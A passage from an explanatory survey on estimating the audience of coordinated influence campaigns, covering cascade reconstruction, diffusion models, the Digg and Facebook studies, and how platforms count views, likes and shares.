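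Simulations supported this, as did tests on four real networks with artificial sharing. Another test used real "sharing" among 217,335 academic papers. A paper with a given phrase in its title counted as a sharer, and the papers citing it counted as exposed. Citation links have a direction, as follows on X do, and the best method was to pick a random link and take the follower's end, which favours people who follow many accounts. A citation network is very different from a social feed, so this is only modest support for using the method on social media.

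Both methods were inaccurate when poorly connected accounts shared a message in a network where popular accounts mostly link to one another. Their errors exceeded 100% on three of the real networks. New fake accounts with few followers could easily be in this position, which would make a campaign that uses them hard to measure.

The exposed fraction alone is also not enough to calculate reach. In the five-sharer example, someone who follows one sharer of A and someone who follows all five both count as exposed, though their chances of seeing the message are 0.2 and 0.67. An analyst could count how many sharers each sampled account follows and apply the reach formula to those counts, but would still need a value for q.

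### Reconstructing the cascade

None of these estimates depends on who passed the message to whom. The five sharers have the same followers whether they all copied the first post or copied one another in a chain. The cascade does matter for working out how much of the sharing came through the campaign's own accounts.

In X's public data, every reshare appears to come directly from the original author. According to X's *Tweet object* documentation, the record for a retweet of a retweet includes the original post but not the retweet in between. The waterworks post, for instance, went from the plumber to the blogger and then to the organiser, but X's data would show both reshares coming from the plumber.

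Researchers usually infer the missing steps from who follows whom and when each person shared the message. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, assume that people reshare a message from whichever of the accounts they follow posted or reshared it most recently. If the organiser follows both the plumber and the blogger, the blogger, who shared it later, counts as the source. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to Bluesky. When a person follows none of the earlier sharers, Cinelli and colleagues leave that person unconnected, whereas the Bluesky study links them to the original author.

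This rule can be wrong. The organiser may have seen the plumber's post and never noticed the blogger's, or decided to share only after seeing both. Follow links show only that a person could have seen a post, a limit that *Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026) also notes. People also find posts through search and recommendations. Even a platform with full click records must decide how to treat someone who opens one person's reshare and then shares the original post.

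DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, measured how much these choices matter. Instead of picking one source for each reshare, they give every earlier sharer a probability:

p = γ · p(followers) + (1 − γ) · p(recency).

The followers term is proportional to each candidate's follower count, the recency term falls as a power of the time since the candidate posted, and γ sets the balance between them. Suppose the organiser reshares 100 seconds after the blogger, who has 5,000 followers, and 1,000 seconds after the plumber, who has 2,000, and nobody else has shared yet. The blogger's followers term is 0.71. If recency falls with the square of the delay, the blogger's recency term is 0.99. With equal weights, the blogger is the source with probability 0.85. Repeatedly drawing sources from these probabilities gives many possible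 versions of each cascade.

DeVerna and colleagues ranked accounts by how many reshares each one received. The rank correlation between the platform's version and their reconstructions was only 0.19 to 0.33 on Twitter, and 0.45 to 0.61 on Bluesky. They also reconstructed 28,062 rumour cascades and compared the results with an earlier study's reconstruction from follow links. For cascades of more than about 100 accounts, the two versions shared less than a fifth of their links. Nobody has a record of the true paths, so these tests show that the methods disagree, but not which one is most accurate.

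*#DebateNight* (2018), a study of automated accounts during a US presidential debate, estimates each user's influence over all the trees that fit the order of the posts, rather than choosing one. Ten reshares allow about 3.6 million trees, since the tenth could have come from any of ten earlier posts, the ninth from any of nine, and so on. Reporting how a campaign's influence varies across possible trees is more honest than reporting a single number from one tree.

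### How much did coordinated accounts add?

Di Marco, Brunetti and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Evaluation of Nodes Influence in Information Cascades*, used reconstructed cascades to score coordinated accounts. They define the accounts' influence on a cascade as

I = Σ d₀(v), summed over every coordinated account v,

where d₀(v) is the number of non-coordinated accounts directly downstream of v. If three ordinary users and one coordinated account reshare from v, then v scores 3. Anyone who reshares from those three ordinary users adds nothing.

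The data came from Cinelli and colleagues, who had collected 11 million tweets about the 2019 UK general election. They classified accounts as coordinated if their retweets placed them in the most similar 1% of pairs. This picked out 1,192 of the 205,277 people who retweeted the posts in the study. Di Marco and colleagues started with 49,331 cascades and analysed the 4,119 that had at least 15 accounts, including at least one coordinated account.

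In the largest cascades, the coordinated accounts' influence was about 10% of the number of accounts. For comparison, the researchers generated random trees of 5 to 100 accounts and placed the coordinated accounts where they would score highest. The highest score was about 60% of the number of accounts in the tree. The researchers concluded that coordinated accounts were quite inefficient and might matter less than people expect.

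Much of the gap between 10% and 60% comes from the small number of coordinated accounts in the real cascades. About 1% of accounts were coordinated in the largest real cascades, compared with about 30% in the best placements. Each real coordinated account therefore had roughly ten ordinary users directly downstream, compared with about two in the best placements.

A better test keeps the number of coordinated accounts the same. A greedy algorithm placed the accounts one by one where they added the most influence, then swapped positions as long as this increased it. In larger cascades, the real accounts still had much less influence than the greedy placement. Random placement of the same number of accounts, repeated ten times per cascade, provided a second comparison. The distributions of influence scores were compared using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions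 and grows as they differ. The real scores had a divergence of 0.097 from random placement and 4.278 from greedy placement, so the real accounts had about as much influence as accounts placed at random.

This still isn't a fair test of a campaign that writes its own posts. Cinelli and colleagues kept only posts whose authors were not coordinated, so the real coordinated accounts could never be at the root of a cascade, but the greedy algorithm could put one there. If ten people reshare directly from the author, a coordinated account scores 10 if it is the author and 0 if it is one of the ten. Most cascades were shallow, with coordinated accounts on average 1.26 steps from the author and other accounts 1.56, so the root was often the best position. The study measures how well coordinated accounts amplified other people's posts, but a campaign that publishes text from a language model may often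 write the original posts.

Counting only direct reshares also affects the result. Cinelli and colleagues had also counted everyone further downstream, and found no consistent pattern. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 were coordinated, and 82% of the ordinary resharers were somewhere downstream of them.

The trees contain only people who reshared, which is the biggest limitation for measuring an audience. A coordinated account whose post appears on 10,000 screens scores zero if nobody reshares it. The data are also from 2019, before language models could write a campaign's posts, and the detection method relies on accounts retweeting the same things. The low scores are decent evidence that these accounts did little to spread other people's posts during that election, but they are very little help in estimating how many people saw a campaign's messages.

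In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) later replaced the greedy algorithm with one that finds the exact maximum influence a fixed number of accounts could have. In the larger UK cascades with more coordinated accounts, the coordinated accounts' actual influence was often about 10% of this maximum. This agrees with the earlier result, but the new benchmark can also put a coordinated account at the root of the cascade.

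### Shortcuts based on position

Some measures score an account by its position in the graph without simulating any spread. The simplest is degree, the number of links an account has. Another is the core number, the largest k for which the account belongs to a group whose members each have at least k links within the group. One finds it by deleting accounts with fewer than k links until every remaining account has at least k, then raising k and repeating. Collective influence, in its simplest form, takes an account's number of links minus one and multiplies it by the sum of each neighbour's number of links minus one.

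In the five-sharer example, ignoring the direction of links and any links outside the example, the scores are as follows:

| Measure | Each sharer of A | Each sharer of B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 100 | 100 |
| Core number | 5 | 1 |
| Collective influence | 31,680 | 0 |

Degree is the same for both messages. The other two measures rank the sharers of A higher, although B has the larger audience. Followers who link to several sharers raise both scores but reduce the number of distinct people reached. Researchers designed these measures to find accounts that can start or sustain a large spread, where such connections can help. An analyst who used them to compare audiences could rank the smaller audience above the larger one.

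Di Marco and colleagues tested core numbers in their 2026 paper, using Twitter's data on state-backed campaigns. For each campaign, they built a network of who had retweeted whom. They ran the independent-cascade model with a probability of 0.3 per link, starting from the campaign's accounts, from the same number of accounts with the highest core numbers, or from random accounts. The high-core accounts generally activated more people than the random ones. The campaign's accounts did as well as the high-core ones in many networks, and better in Ecuador and in most of the campaigns linked to Iran. Campaigns linked to Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse.

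This looks very different from the UK result, but the retweet networks include the retweets that the campaigns' own accounts received. A campaign account that many people retweeted has many outgoing links, so it will score as influential in the model. The seeds also count towards the total. In the United Arab Emirates network, the campaign's accounts made up 37% of all accounts, so each starting set had activated 37% of the network before any spread took place. The test shows that these accounts were well placed among people who retweet, but it can't show how many people saw their posts. Di Marco and colleagues did not include collective influence among the measures they compared.

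Structural virality measures the shape of a cascade as the average number of steps between all pairs of accounts in the tree. It is 1.8 when ten people reshare directly from the author, and 4 when the same ten reshare in a single chain. It can separate a broadcast from a message that spread person to person, but it doesn't account for how many followers each account has. A celebrity's post that ten people reshare directly will usually reach far more people than a post passed along a chain of ten private accounts, despite its lower score.

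Structural virality also depends heavily on how the cascade is reconstructed. In X's data every cascade is a star, with each repost linked directly to the original post, so structural virality is always below 2. *Did State-sponsored Trolls Shape the 2016 US Presidential Election Discourse?* (2020) calls the star and the tree inferred from follow links two rather extreme cases. DeVerna and colleagues found that structural virality rose as they gave more weight to recency in the reconstruction, even though the same users had shared the posts.

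### Estimating an audience from group sizes

WhatsApp has no public follower graph, and encryption prevents even the company from reading messages. Liu, Rahimian and Garimella therefore asked people to donate their data for *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*. About 3,500 users in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh gave access to 5,953 groups, which contained more than 5 million messages from 2023 and 2024. The median group had 104 members.

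The researchers matched copies of the same text, image or video across groups and noted when each copy first appeared. From the timing, they inferred which group had probably passed the message to which. They assumed their sample contained about 2% of all groups and looked for a complete tree that would produce the observed fragments if only 2% of its groups were visible. The tree's parameters are b, the number of new groups each group passes the message to, and h, the number of steps. They then simulated complete trees, gave each group a size drawn from the real data, and added up the members.

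By one estimate, harmful WhatsApp messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda) reached about five times as many people as normal ones. But a fact-checker had labelled only messages that WhatsApp marked as "forwarded many times", so all the harmful messages in the comparison were already popular. In a fairer comparison, with normal messages that people had forwarded as often, their estimated audience was nearly twice as large.

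The estimates are much better for comparing messages than for counting people, because an error in the sampling rate could change the estimated audience several times over but hardly affect the ratio between messages. A tree with branching b and depth h contains about (b^(h+1) − 1)/(b − 1) groups. The average values for misinformation, b = 3.68 and h = 4.86, give about 770 groups, compared with about 170 for unlabelled messages. Liu and colleagues repeated the fit with other sampling rates. Their values for misinformation imply about 1,600 groups if the sample contains 1% of all groups, but about 300 if it contains 5%. The ratio to unlabelled messages stays between four and five across these rates.

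Adding up group sizes also counts people once for every group they belong to and includes members who never opened the message. The total is closer to the sum of follower counts in the five-sharer example than to reach. Estimating reach from it would require data on how much the groups overlap and how many members read what others post.

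## Do the models' predictions match how far real messages travel?

The examples so far used convenient round numbers for the chance that a message passes along a link. An analyst studying a real platform needs a source for these probabilities, and the choice can greatly change the predicted spread, as it did in the physicists' network.

### Where the probabilities come from

Many researchers simply assume the values. *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization* (Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan, 2011) describes three common conventions. One gives every link the same probability, such as 0.01. Another picks each link's probability at random from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The third uses one divided by the number of accounts the receiving person follows, so if someone follows 50 accounts, each has a 2% chance of activating them. Researchers often use the third rule to set the weights in the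 linear threshold model too. Because that model's thresholds are random, it then needs no data on past behaviour.

The one-over-the-number-followed rule makes some strange predictions. Someone who follows a single account would reshare everything it posts, while someone who follows 50 would reshare 64% of the messages that all 50 had shared. Researchers still use rules of this kind. In 2026, for example, Spaeh and colleagues generated their "observed cascades" by keeping each link with a probability of one over an account's number of links.

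Goyal and colleagues instead learned the probabilities from past cascades among about 13,000 users of Flixster, where people rate films, and 15,000 users of the photo site Flickr, where they join interest groups. They found the link probabilities that best explained 80% of the cascades and kept the other 20% for testing. For each test cascade, they started the independent-cascade model from the people who had acted before any of their friends did, and compared the predicted number of participants with the real one.

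The learned probabilities gave by far the most accurate predictions overall, though they underestimated the larger cascades. On Flixster, a uniform probability of 0.01 worked well only for small cascades. The other two conventions worked well only for the few very large ones, because they nearly always predicted a large spread.

This was a fairly easy test, because someone forecasting a campaign would not know everyone who will pick up the message independently, and these people count towards the total. Friends may also rate the same film because it has just come out, so the learned probabilities may partly measure shared interests.

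Goyal and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't need link probabilities. Whenever someone acts, the method divides the credit among the people they follow who acted earlier, then passes each share back in the same way. On the four-account graph, if d shares after b and c, then b and c each get half the credit. Both got the message from a, so a ends up with full credit for d. To predict spread, the method averages these credits over past actions and adds them up over all users. In their tests, its predictions were more accurate than those of the standard models with learned probabilities.

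Learning a separate probability for every link takes a lot of data. *Network Inference and Influence Maximization from Samples* (2021) proves that for a network of n accounts,

t = 256 / (ε²α²γ³) · ln(12n/δ)

past cascades are enough to get every probability right to within ε, except with a failure chance of δ. Here γ is the smallest share of cascades that any account starts, and α is the smallest chance that an account is still inactive after the first step. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many cascades, and halving γ takes eight times as many. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer may do in practice. But a newly created fake account has not started any cascades, which makes γ zero, and the guarantee then fails however much data there is on everyone else.

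Probabilities learned from old, human-written posts may also be wrong for text from a language model. *Designed to Spread* (2025) criticises existing diffusion models for ignoring content and the standard ones for assuming fixed influence probabilities between people. Under that assumption, a probability learned from a blogger's posts about football would also be used for an AI-written post about the waterworks. The estimate will be too low if readers find the AI-written text more convincing than the earlier posts, and too high if they learn to recognise it and scroll past.

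To test the effect of small errors in the probabilities, Goyal and colleagues randomly varied each learned value by up to 20%, and the predictions hardly changed. But random errors on many links largely cancel out. If people began responding differently to a whole type of text, the errors would add up because all the links would shift in the same direction.

### The Digg test

The independent-cascade model performed poorly in an early test on real cascades. In *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011) studied Digg, a site where voting for a news story worked like a reshare because it showed the story to everyone who followed the voter. The data covered 3,553 stories that reached Digg's front page in June 2009, on a graph of 279,634 users and 1.7 million links.

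Most stories did not spread far through the graph. The researchers traced each story's cascade from its submitter to everyone connected to that person through follow links. The average cascade had 156 voters, and only three had more than 1,000. The largest, about Michael Jackson's death, reached about 5% of active users, while most reached less than 0.1%.

They then simulated 140,000 cascades on the same graph, trying many link probabilities. A cascade can spread to a large part of the network only if the link probability is above a value called the epidemic threshold. Otherwise it dies out quickly. The threshold is about one over the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which is a table of who follows whom. This eigenvalue measures how fast the number of paths through the graph grows with each step. The threshold was 0.00587 for Digg, and it rose to 0.00928 when the researchers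 rewired the graph at random while keeping everyone's number of links the same. Tightly knit groups therefore make it easier for a cascade to start, but they also slow its later growth a little.

Among users with exactly one friend who had voted for a story, 1.3% voted for it too, which is more than twice the threshold. At that probability, the model predicts cascades roughly ten times larger than the real ones.

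The threshold is much lower than the average follower count implies because a few users had far more followers than the rest. An analyst who used only the average would have made the opposite mistake and predicted that every story would die almost immediately. The average user had about six followers, and 6 × 0.013 is about 0.08 new voters per vote.

The model failed because of how it treats repeated exposure. About 63% of the people exposed to a story had more than one friend who voted for it, and the model gives each of these friends a separate chance of success. After ten exposures, the predicted chance of voting is

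1 − (1 − 0.013)^10 = 0.123,

or about 12%. The observed rate was about a tenth of that, so ten friends' votes had little more effect than one. The model's prediction was already too high for two friends.

Ver Steeg and colleagues replaced this rule with what they call the friend-saturation model. A person decides once, on first seeing that a friend has voted, so the chance of voting is 1.3% whether they see one friend's vote or ten. As a cascade grows, more of each new voter's followers have already turned the story down, so each vote brings in fewer new people. Each person also decides only once in Biondi and colleagues' model, described earlier.

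With this change, simulated cascades shrank to about a tenth of their earlier size and closely matched the real ones. This is strong evidence that the original model was wrong about repeated exposure. But the researchers estimated each real story's probability by dividing its voters by the number of people exposed, which requires knowing how the cascade ended, so the match was not a forecast. They also studied only stories that Digg had promoted to its front page, which were more popular than most. The friend-saturation model also leaves out a decline in the real probability, which began once about 100 people had voted.

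Even a perfect prediction of votes would not show how large the audience was. In this study, "exposed" means that a friend had voted, so an exposed person could have seen the story but may not have. The 1.3% combines the chance that someone visited Digg and noticed the story with the chance that they then voted for it. The vote count would be the same if 2% noticed the story and 65% of those voted, or if 65% noticed it and 2% of those voted, but the audience would be more than thirty times larger in the second case.

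### Small errors near the threshold

On the Digg graph, the independent-cascade model produced cascades of about 500 votes only for a very narrow range of probabilities near the threshold. A simpler model helps explain why. Suppose each sharer leads to R new sharers on average, and no two sharers have followers in common. The expected number of sharers, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1.

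The total is 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99, so a 10% increase in R makes the cascade ten times larger. Once R reaches 1, the sum is infinite, and only the size of the network limits the spread.

R is roughly the link probability divided by the threshold. On Digg, an R of 0.9, which predicts about ten sharers, would correspond to a link probability of about 0.0053. An R of 0.99, which predicts about a hundred, would correspond to about 0.0058. Telling these probabilities apart with reasonable confidence, at two standard errors, would take nearly 80,000 recorded exposures, all to posts that people were equally likely to share. An analyst with data on a few hundred exposures can't tell which number of sharers to expect.

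This problem is easy to overlook in papers about algorithms. Požar and Krész point out that researchers often test seed-selection methods at fairly low link probabilities, where messages don't spread far and the methods differ less.

### Crowded feeds

People also pay less attention to each post when their feeds are full. *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) measured this effect among 5.7 million active Twitter users over three months in 2009. A user's chance of retweeting any one tweet was roughly constant if they received fewer than about 30 tweets an hour. Above that rate, the chance fell, in proportion to the number of tweets per hour raised to the power −0.65. Someone who received 300 tweets an hour was therefore about 22% as likely to retweet each one as someone who received 30.

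About 10% of users received more than 30 tweets an hour, but they produced 45% of all retweets. They also had far more followers than other users. An analyst who applies the retweet rate of typical users to everyone will therefore overestimate how readily the best-connected accounts pass messages on.

Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues extended the independent-cascade model so that each account's chance of resharing depends on how many posts it receives. They ran 50,000 cascades at each traffic level on an artificial network of 1,024 accounts. More than 12% of cascades reached at least three accounts when accounts posted at an average rate of 1, but only 0.1% did at a rate of 100. Background traffic may therefore help explain why most real cascades stay small, but the researchers did not check whether the extended model predicts the sizes of particular cascades.

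This effect matters for campaigns that use AI to post in bulk. If their posts raised a feed's traffic from 30 to 60 posts an hour, the formula implies that each post's chance of a retweet would fall by about 36%. But the formula comes from comparing different users, and a person whose feed suddenly fills up may react differently.

*Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World* (Hodas and Lerman, 2013) found a similar pattern on Digg and Twitter. The more accounts someone followed, the less likely they were to respond to any one post, after adjusting for how active they were. Most responses came within minutes of a post's arrival. Responses apparently fell off because posts sink down the feed, since Twitter links several days old did about as well as new ones when they reappeared at the top. Both sites showed friends' posts in chronological order, so these results may not apply to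 feeds ranked by an algorithm.

The rule that sets each link's probability to one over the number of accounts followed is also a crude way to model divided attention. On the 2009 Twitter data, it correctly predicts that people who follow more accounts are less likely to retweet a given tweet, but not by how much. It predicts that following ten times as many accounts always cuts the chance of a retweet to a tenth. In the data, people who followed ten times as many accounts received about ten times as many tweets. With that increase, the chance of a retweet barely changed for people with quiet feeds, and fell to about 22% of its earlier value for those already receiving 30 tweets an hour.

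### When repetition does help

On Digg, seeing several friends vote for a story made hardly any difference. Other behaviours do become more likely with repetition. Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues looked at three of them on Twitter: using a particular hashtag, starting to mark retweets with "RT", and adopting the link-shortening service bit.ly. They calculated

P(k) = I(k)/E(k),

where E(k) is the number of people who at some point followed exactly k users of the hashtag, convention or service, and I(k) is how many of them took it up before that number rose to k + 1. If 1,000 people at some point follow exactly two users of a hashtag, and 20 of them start using it before a third does, P(2) is 2%.

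For all three behaviours, people became more likely to adopt after several exposures, and the effect was much stronger for those who received few tweets. Their highest adoption rates for hashtags were about ten times those of people who received many. Some of this could be due to similarity, because someone who follows many users of a hashtag probably shares their interests and might have used it anyway.

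Ver Steeg and colleagues cite studies of other behaviours that fall in between. On Amazon, two recommendations made a purchase more likely than one did, but usually less than twice as likely. The chance of joining a group rose with the number of friends already in it and levelled off at around 10 to 20 friends.

The flat result on Digg has two other possible explanations. People with ten friends who voted for a story usually follow many accounts, so they pay less attention to each one, which could hide a real effect of repetition. Ver Steeg and colleagues also raise this possibility. Hodas and Lerman explain that a second vote on Digg changed only the number on a small badge and did not move the story back up a user's feed. On Twitter, each retweet put the link at the top again, giving people another chance to see it.

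So the right model for an influence campaign depends on what the analyst is counting. Resharing a news link is fairly similar to voting on Digg, so friend saturation seems a sensible starting point, at least where repeats are not very visible. Adopting a campaign's slogan or hashtag is closer to the Twitter behaviours, where repetition helped. Neither study used AI-written posts.

### Sharers whom the graph can't explain

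Cascade models also don't account for people who share a post before anyone they follow does, for example after finding it on a trending list or another website.

In *Revisiting Information Diffusion Beyond Explicit Social Ties*, Tamura, Tsugawa and Watabe (2025) studied such reposts in four Twitter datasets. Earlier work they cite traced only about half of all sharing to follow links and another 13% to interactions such as quotes. Another study they cite attributed 29% of diffusion to influences outside the follow network.

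The share of unexplained reposts rose with distance from the original author in the follow graph. If missing data were the only cause, that share should have been about the same at every distance, so Tamura and colleagues concluded that some people had found the posts outside the network. These reposts tended to generate less further sharing than ordinary ones. A model that ignores them may therefore predict much of the chain correctly but miss many of the places the message reached. This is a particular problem when judging whether a campaign has spread beyond its home community.

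*Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion* (Furukawa and Tsugawa, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Several algorithms are meant to limit the spread of harmful messages by blocking a small number of links, and they work well on simulated cascades. One of them, NetMelt, picks the links whose removal most reduces the largest eigenvalue, which sets the epidemic threshold.

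Furukawa and Tsugawa applied these algorithms to logs of real cascades on Twitter and Douban, a Chinese site where people post about books. They removed links and assumed that a person would no longer share a message if no remaining path led to them from someone who had found it independently. For a set of 90 popular tweets, NetMelt had to remove about half of the 3.1 million follow links to halve the total size of the cascades. Even when they assumed, more optimistically, that each person got the message from only one source, halving the cascades required removing 10% to 50% of the links, depending on the dataset.

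The main reason seems to be that many cascades had a large number of independent starting points, which removing links cannot block. The data are from 2010 to 2018, and nobody blocked any links, so these are estimates of what would have happened. They are still a good reason to doubt forecasts that start a cascade only from a campaign's own accounts.

### Facebook's exposure records

The studies above count people who shared, voted or adopted something. Facebook's records of the 2020 US election also include how often people saw each post. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) covers about 1.02 billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Meta, Facebook's owner, paid for the project and its employees took part, but it had agreed not to block papers because of their findings.

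The researchers had the full reshare tree for each of the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. These posts made up 1.2% of all posts but received 54.5% of the views. They averaged 919 reshares each, 99.6% had at least 1,000 views, and 1.6% had more than a million.

Studying only these large cascades would miss 45.5% of the views. The real fraction is higher because the study leaves out posts that nobody reshared. These figures also measure impressions (total views) rather than reach (the number of different people who saw a post).

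Most of the large trees were shallow, with fewer than five steps from the original post to the last reshare. Pages, the accounts that celebrities, media outlets and brands use, started more than half of the large trees. Pages could have any number of followers, and had about 18,000 on average, with a median of 859. Ordinary users had an average of 495 friends and could not have more than 5,000.

Among the posts with at least 100 reshares, those from Pages usually had more views:

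| Who posted it | Over 100,000 views | Over a million views |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, all posts | 24.4% | 1.8% |
| Users, all posts | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Pages, posts rated false | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Users, posts rated false | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Chains between ordinary users can therefore reach a very large audience, and users' posts passed a million views about as often as posts from Pages. But below a million views, starting with many followers was a big advantage.

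Individual users started 89% of the large trees for posts that fact-checkers had rated false. These posts travelled through longer chains than other posts with the same number of reshares, and they spread more slowly. González-Bailón and colleagues think Facebook's rules probably caused this pattern, because they reduced the visibility of Pages and groups that repeatedly posted false claims but did not do the same for individual users. Misinformation might not depend on long chains on a platform with different rules.

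A measure based only on reshare chains can give a badly wrong estimate of a post's audience. Suppose a Page with 18,000 followers publishes a post that 10% of them see and nobody reshares. Its audience is 1,800. Another post passes along a chain of ten users, each with 495 friends, of whom 10% see it. Even if the users have no friends in common, its audience is only about 500. But the second post has nine reshares and the first has none, so ranking them by reshares puts the post with the smaller audience first.

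An analyst using the independent-cascade model can avoid this mistake by also counting the followers of the original poster and of everyone who shared the message. The Facebook study could not test whether this count gives the right audience, because Meta did not let the researchers see the social graph.

The study also shows that learned probabilities can quickly go out of date. Large trees of posts rated false received about 50 million views a day in July and almost none just before the November election, but views jumped the day after the vote. The researchers believe stricter moderation is the simplest explanation, although they had no comparison group to test this. A model using link probabilities learned from such posts in July would have predicted far too many views in late October.

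### Tests on recent posts

Much of this evidence is from before 2021. *MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested cascade and threshold models on a more recent event, the November 2025 leak of reviewers' identities at the AI conference ICLR. The researchers collected posts and responses from Twitter and two Chinese platforms, Weibo and RedNote, and used each model to predict the total amount of sharing and commenting.

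The standard independent-cascade model was wrong by 82% on RedNote and 62% on Twitter. One version of the threshold model did better on Twitter, with an error of 22%. The researchers' own simulator, in which language models play the users and can also find posts through search and recommendations, was wrong by 2% to 7% across the three platforms.

These large errors are partly due to the inputs. All the cascade and threshold models set link weights to one divided by the number of accounts a user follows, instead of estimating them from past data. The RedNote graph also had just 1,933 links among 1,476 users, so messages had few routes in models where they spread only along links.

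The simulator's success is decent evidence that follow links alone were not enough to explain how this news spread, but it does not show that the simulator could predict the audience of the next event. Its users were people who had taken part in the real event, so it did not have to predict which of millions of other people would ignore the news. The chance of seeing a post from a followed account was set to 1 on Weibo and RedNote but 0.055 on Twitter, a difference large enough to suggest some tuning. The test also covered one event, with only 130 users on Weibo.

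The shape of a cascade may not help much in predicting its size either. *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow* (2026) analysed about 58,000 cascades on X with a measure of how strongly the links in a cascade run in one direction. The measure was closely related to the share of activity at the cascade's peak, but not to how large the cascade became.

### Ranking campaigns or counting people

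A model can rank campaigns correctly even if it makes every audience ten times too large. Near the threshold, a small error in R can also distort the campaigns' relative sizes. Suppose two campaigns have true R values of 0.5 and 0.9, which give 2 and 10 sharers on average. If an analyst overestimates both R values by 10%, the predictions are 2.2 and 100 sharers. The order is still right, but the larger campaign appears to be 45 times the size of the smaller one instead of five times.

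The ranking itself can change if the model gets repeated exposure wrong. In the earlier example with five sharers, message A had 80 followers who followed all five and 100 who followed only one, while message B had 500 who each followed one. If the chance of resharing after one exposure is 1.3%, as on Digg, the expected number of new sharers in the next step depends on what repetition does:

| Effect of five exposures | New sharers of A | New sharers of B |
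|---|---|---|
| Five separate chances, 6.3% in total (independent cascade) | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Same as one exposure, 1.3% (friend saturation) | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| Strong reinforcement, for example 10% | 9.3 | 6.5 |

The two messages spread almost equally far in the standard model. B spreads much further if people respond to repetition as they did on Digg, but A spreads further if repetition strongly increases sharing. An analyst who doesn't know how people respond to repetition can't predict which message will spread further, even with the complete graph.

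Goyal and colleagues' data show that the source of the link probabilities can also affect rankings. They used the independent-cascade model to choose the 50 most influential starting accounts on each site, once for each set of probabilities. On Flixster, at most six of the accounts chosen with learned probabilities were also chosen under any one of the three conventions. On Flickr, none were. But when the researchers randomly changed the learned probabilities by up to 20%, 44 of the 50 accounts stayed the same on both sites.

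Rankings based on learned probabilities therefore seem fairly robust to random noise, while rankings based on assumed values may reflect the assumption more than the accounts. The learned values also predicted real spread better, so the rankings based on them are probably more accurate. Goyal and colleagues compared the choices without sending any messages. A field trial could test the rankings more directly by starting the same harmless message from each set of accounts and recording how many people see it.

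## What do platform engagement counts miss, and what do they overstate?

Cascade and threshold models need a follower graph and realistic link probabilities, while view and like counts are publicly visible on most posts. News reports on influence campaigns usually quote these counts. The counts don't measure how many people a campaign reached, although they seem to have a big advantage over a model because they record what happened on the platform.

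### What counts as a view, a like or a share

X defines a view broadly. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views a post adds to its count, wherever on X they see it and whether or not they follow the author. Authors' views of their own posts count too, and one person can be counted more than once. However, people who see a post embedded in a news site's article aren't counted.

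YouTube used to count a view of a Short, its brief vertical video format, only after someone had watched for a minimum number of seconds, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes Shorts View Counts, No Change To Monetization*. Since March 31, 2025, it has counted every start or replay. Google made the same change to the view counts that researchers download through YouTube's data interface. The new rule is similar to how TikTok and Instagram count views, according to Dexerto's *YouTube just made a big change to how views are counted*.

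On August 24, 2026, YouTube also dropped the minimum watch time for counting views of long videos and live streams, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Changes How It Counts Views On Long-Form & Live*. If a video starts to play because someone's cursor rests on its thumbnail, YouTube now counts a view from the first frame.

Suppose a Short starts playing in 1,000 people's feeds. 600 people swipe away at once and 400 keep watching, 100 of whom watch it twice. The old rule gives about 500 views and the new one gives 1,100. If reach includes everyone who had the clip on their screen, it is 1,000, and the new count is closer. But the 600 who swiped away may have seen only a face and a logo. If the message was spoken, most of the people included in the new count never heard it.

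The changes also make it harder to compare videos over time. *YouTube Is Changing How Views Are Counted* (Rentz, 2026) recommends using "engaged views", a separate figure that generally leaves out people who stop watching within the first few seconds. But YouTube gives this figure to channel owners and people they authorise, so an outsider studying a campaign's channel can't normally get it.

Paid ads can also add to a video's public view count. According to an earlier version of YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, a skippable ad of 11 to 30 seconds added a view only if someone watched all of it or interacted with it. YouTube now also counts ads that viewers can't skip, and it counts an ad in the Shorts feed as soon as it starts.

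A like means that an account pressed a button, and each account can like a post only once. Shares differ more between platforms. A repost on X passes the post to the account's followers, while sharing a YouTube video usually means sending a link somewhere else. YouTube's Data API does not provide share counts.

### People the counts leave out

Most people who see a post do nothing that anyone else can observe. *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (Silva, Giovanini and colleagues, 2020) analyzes Facebook's records of 3,286 Russian ads from 2015 to 2017. Its averages imply about 38.8 million impressions and 3.5 million clicks, or 11 impressions per click. The paper also cites Facebook's estimate that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of the ads. Even if every click came from a different person, roughly two-thirds of those people never clicked.

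Multiplying clicks by 11 would still be a poor way to estimate a single ad's impressions. One ad had 165,121 impressions and at most 2,182 clicks, or more than 75 impressions per click. Another had 8,429 impressions and at least 2,214 clicks, or fewer than four impressions per click. The ratio for ordinary posts could also be different, because advertisers pay to choose who sees an ad.

Impressions set an upper limit on reach. Silva and colleagues also write that over 126 million Americans were exposed to the ads, but 38.8 million impressions can't reach that many people. The larger figure probably refers to the Russian operation's unpaid posts.

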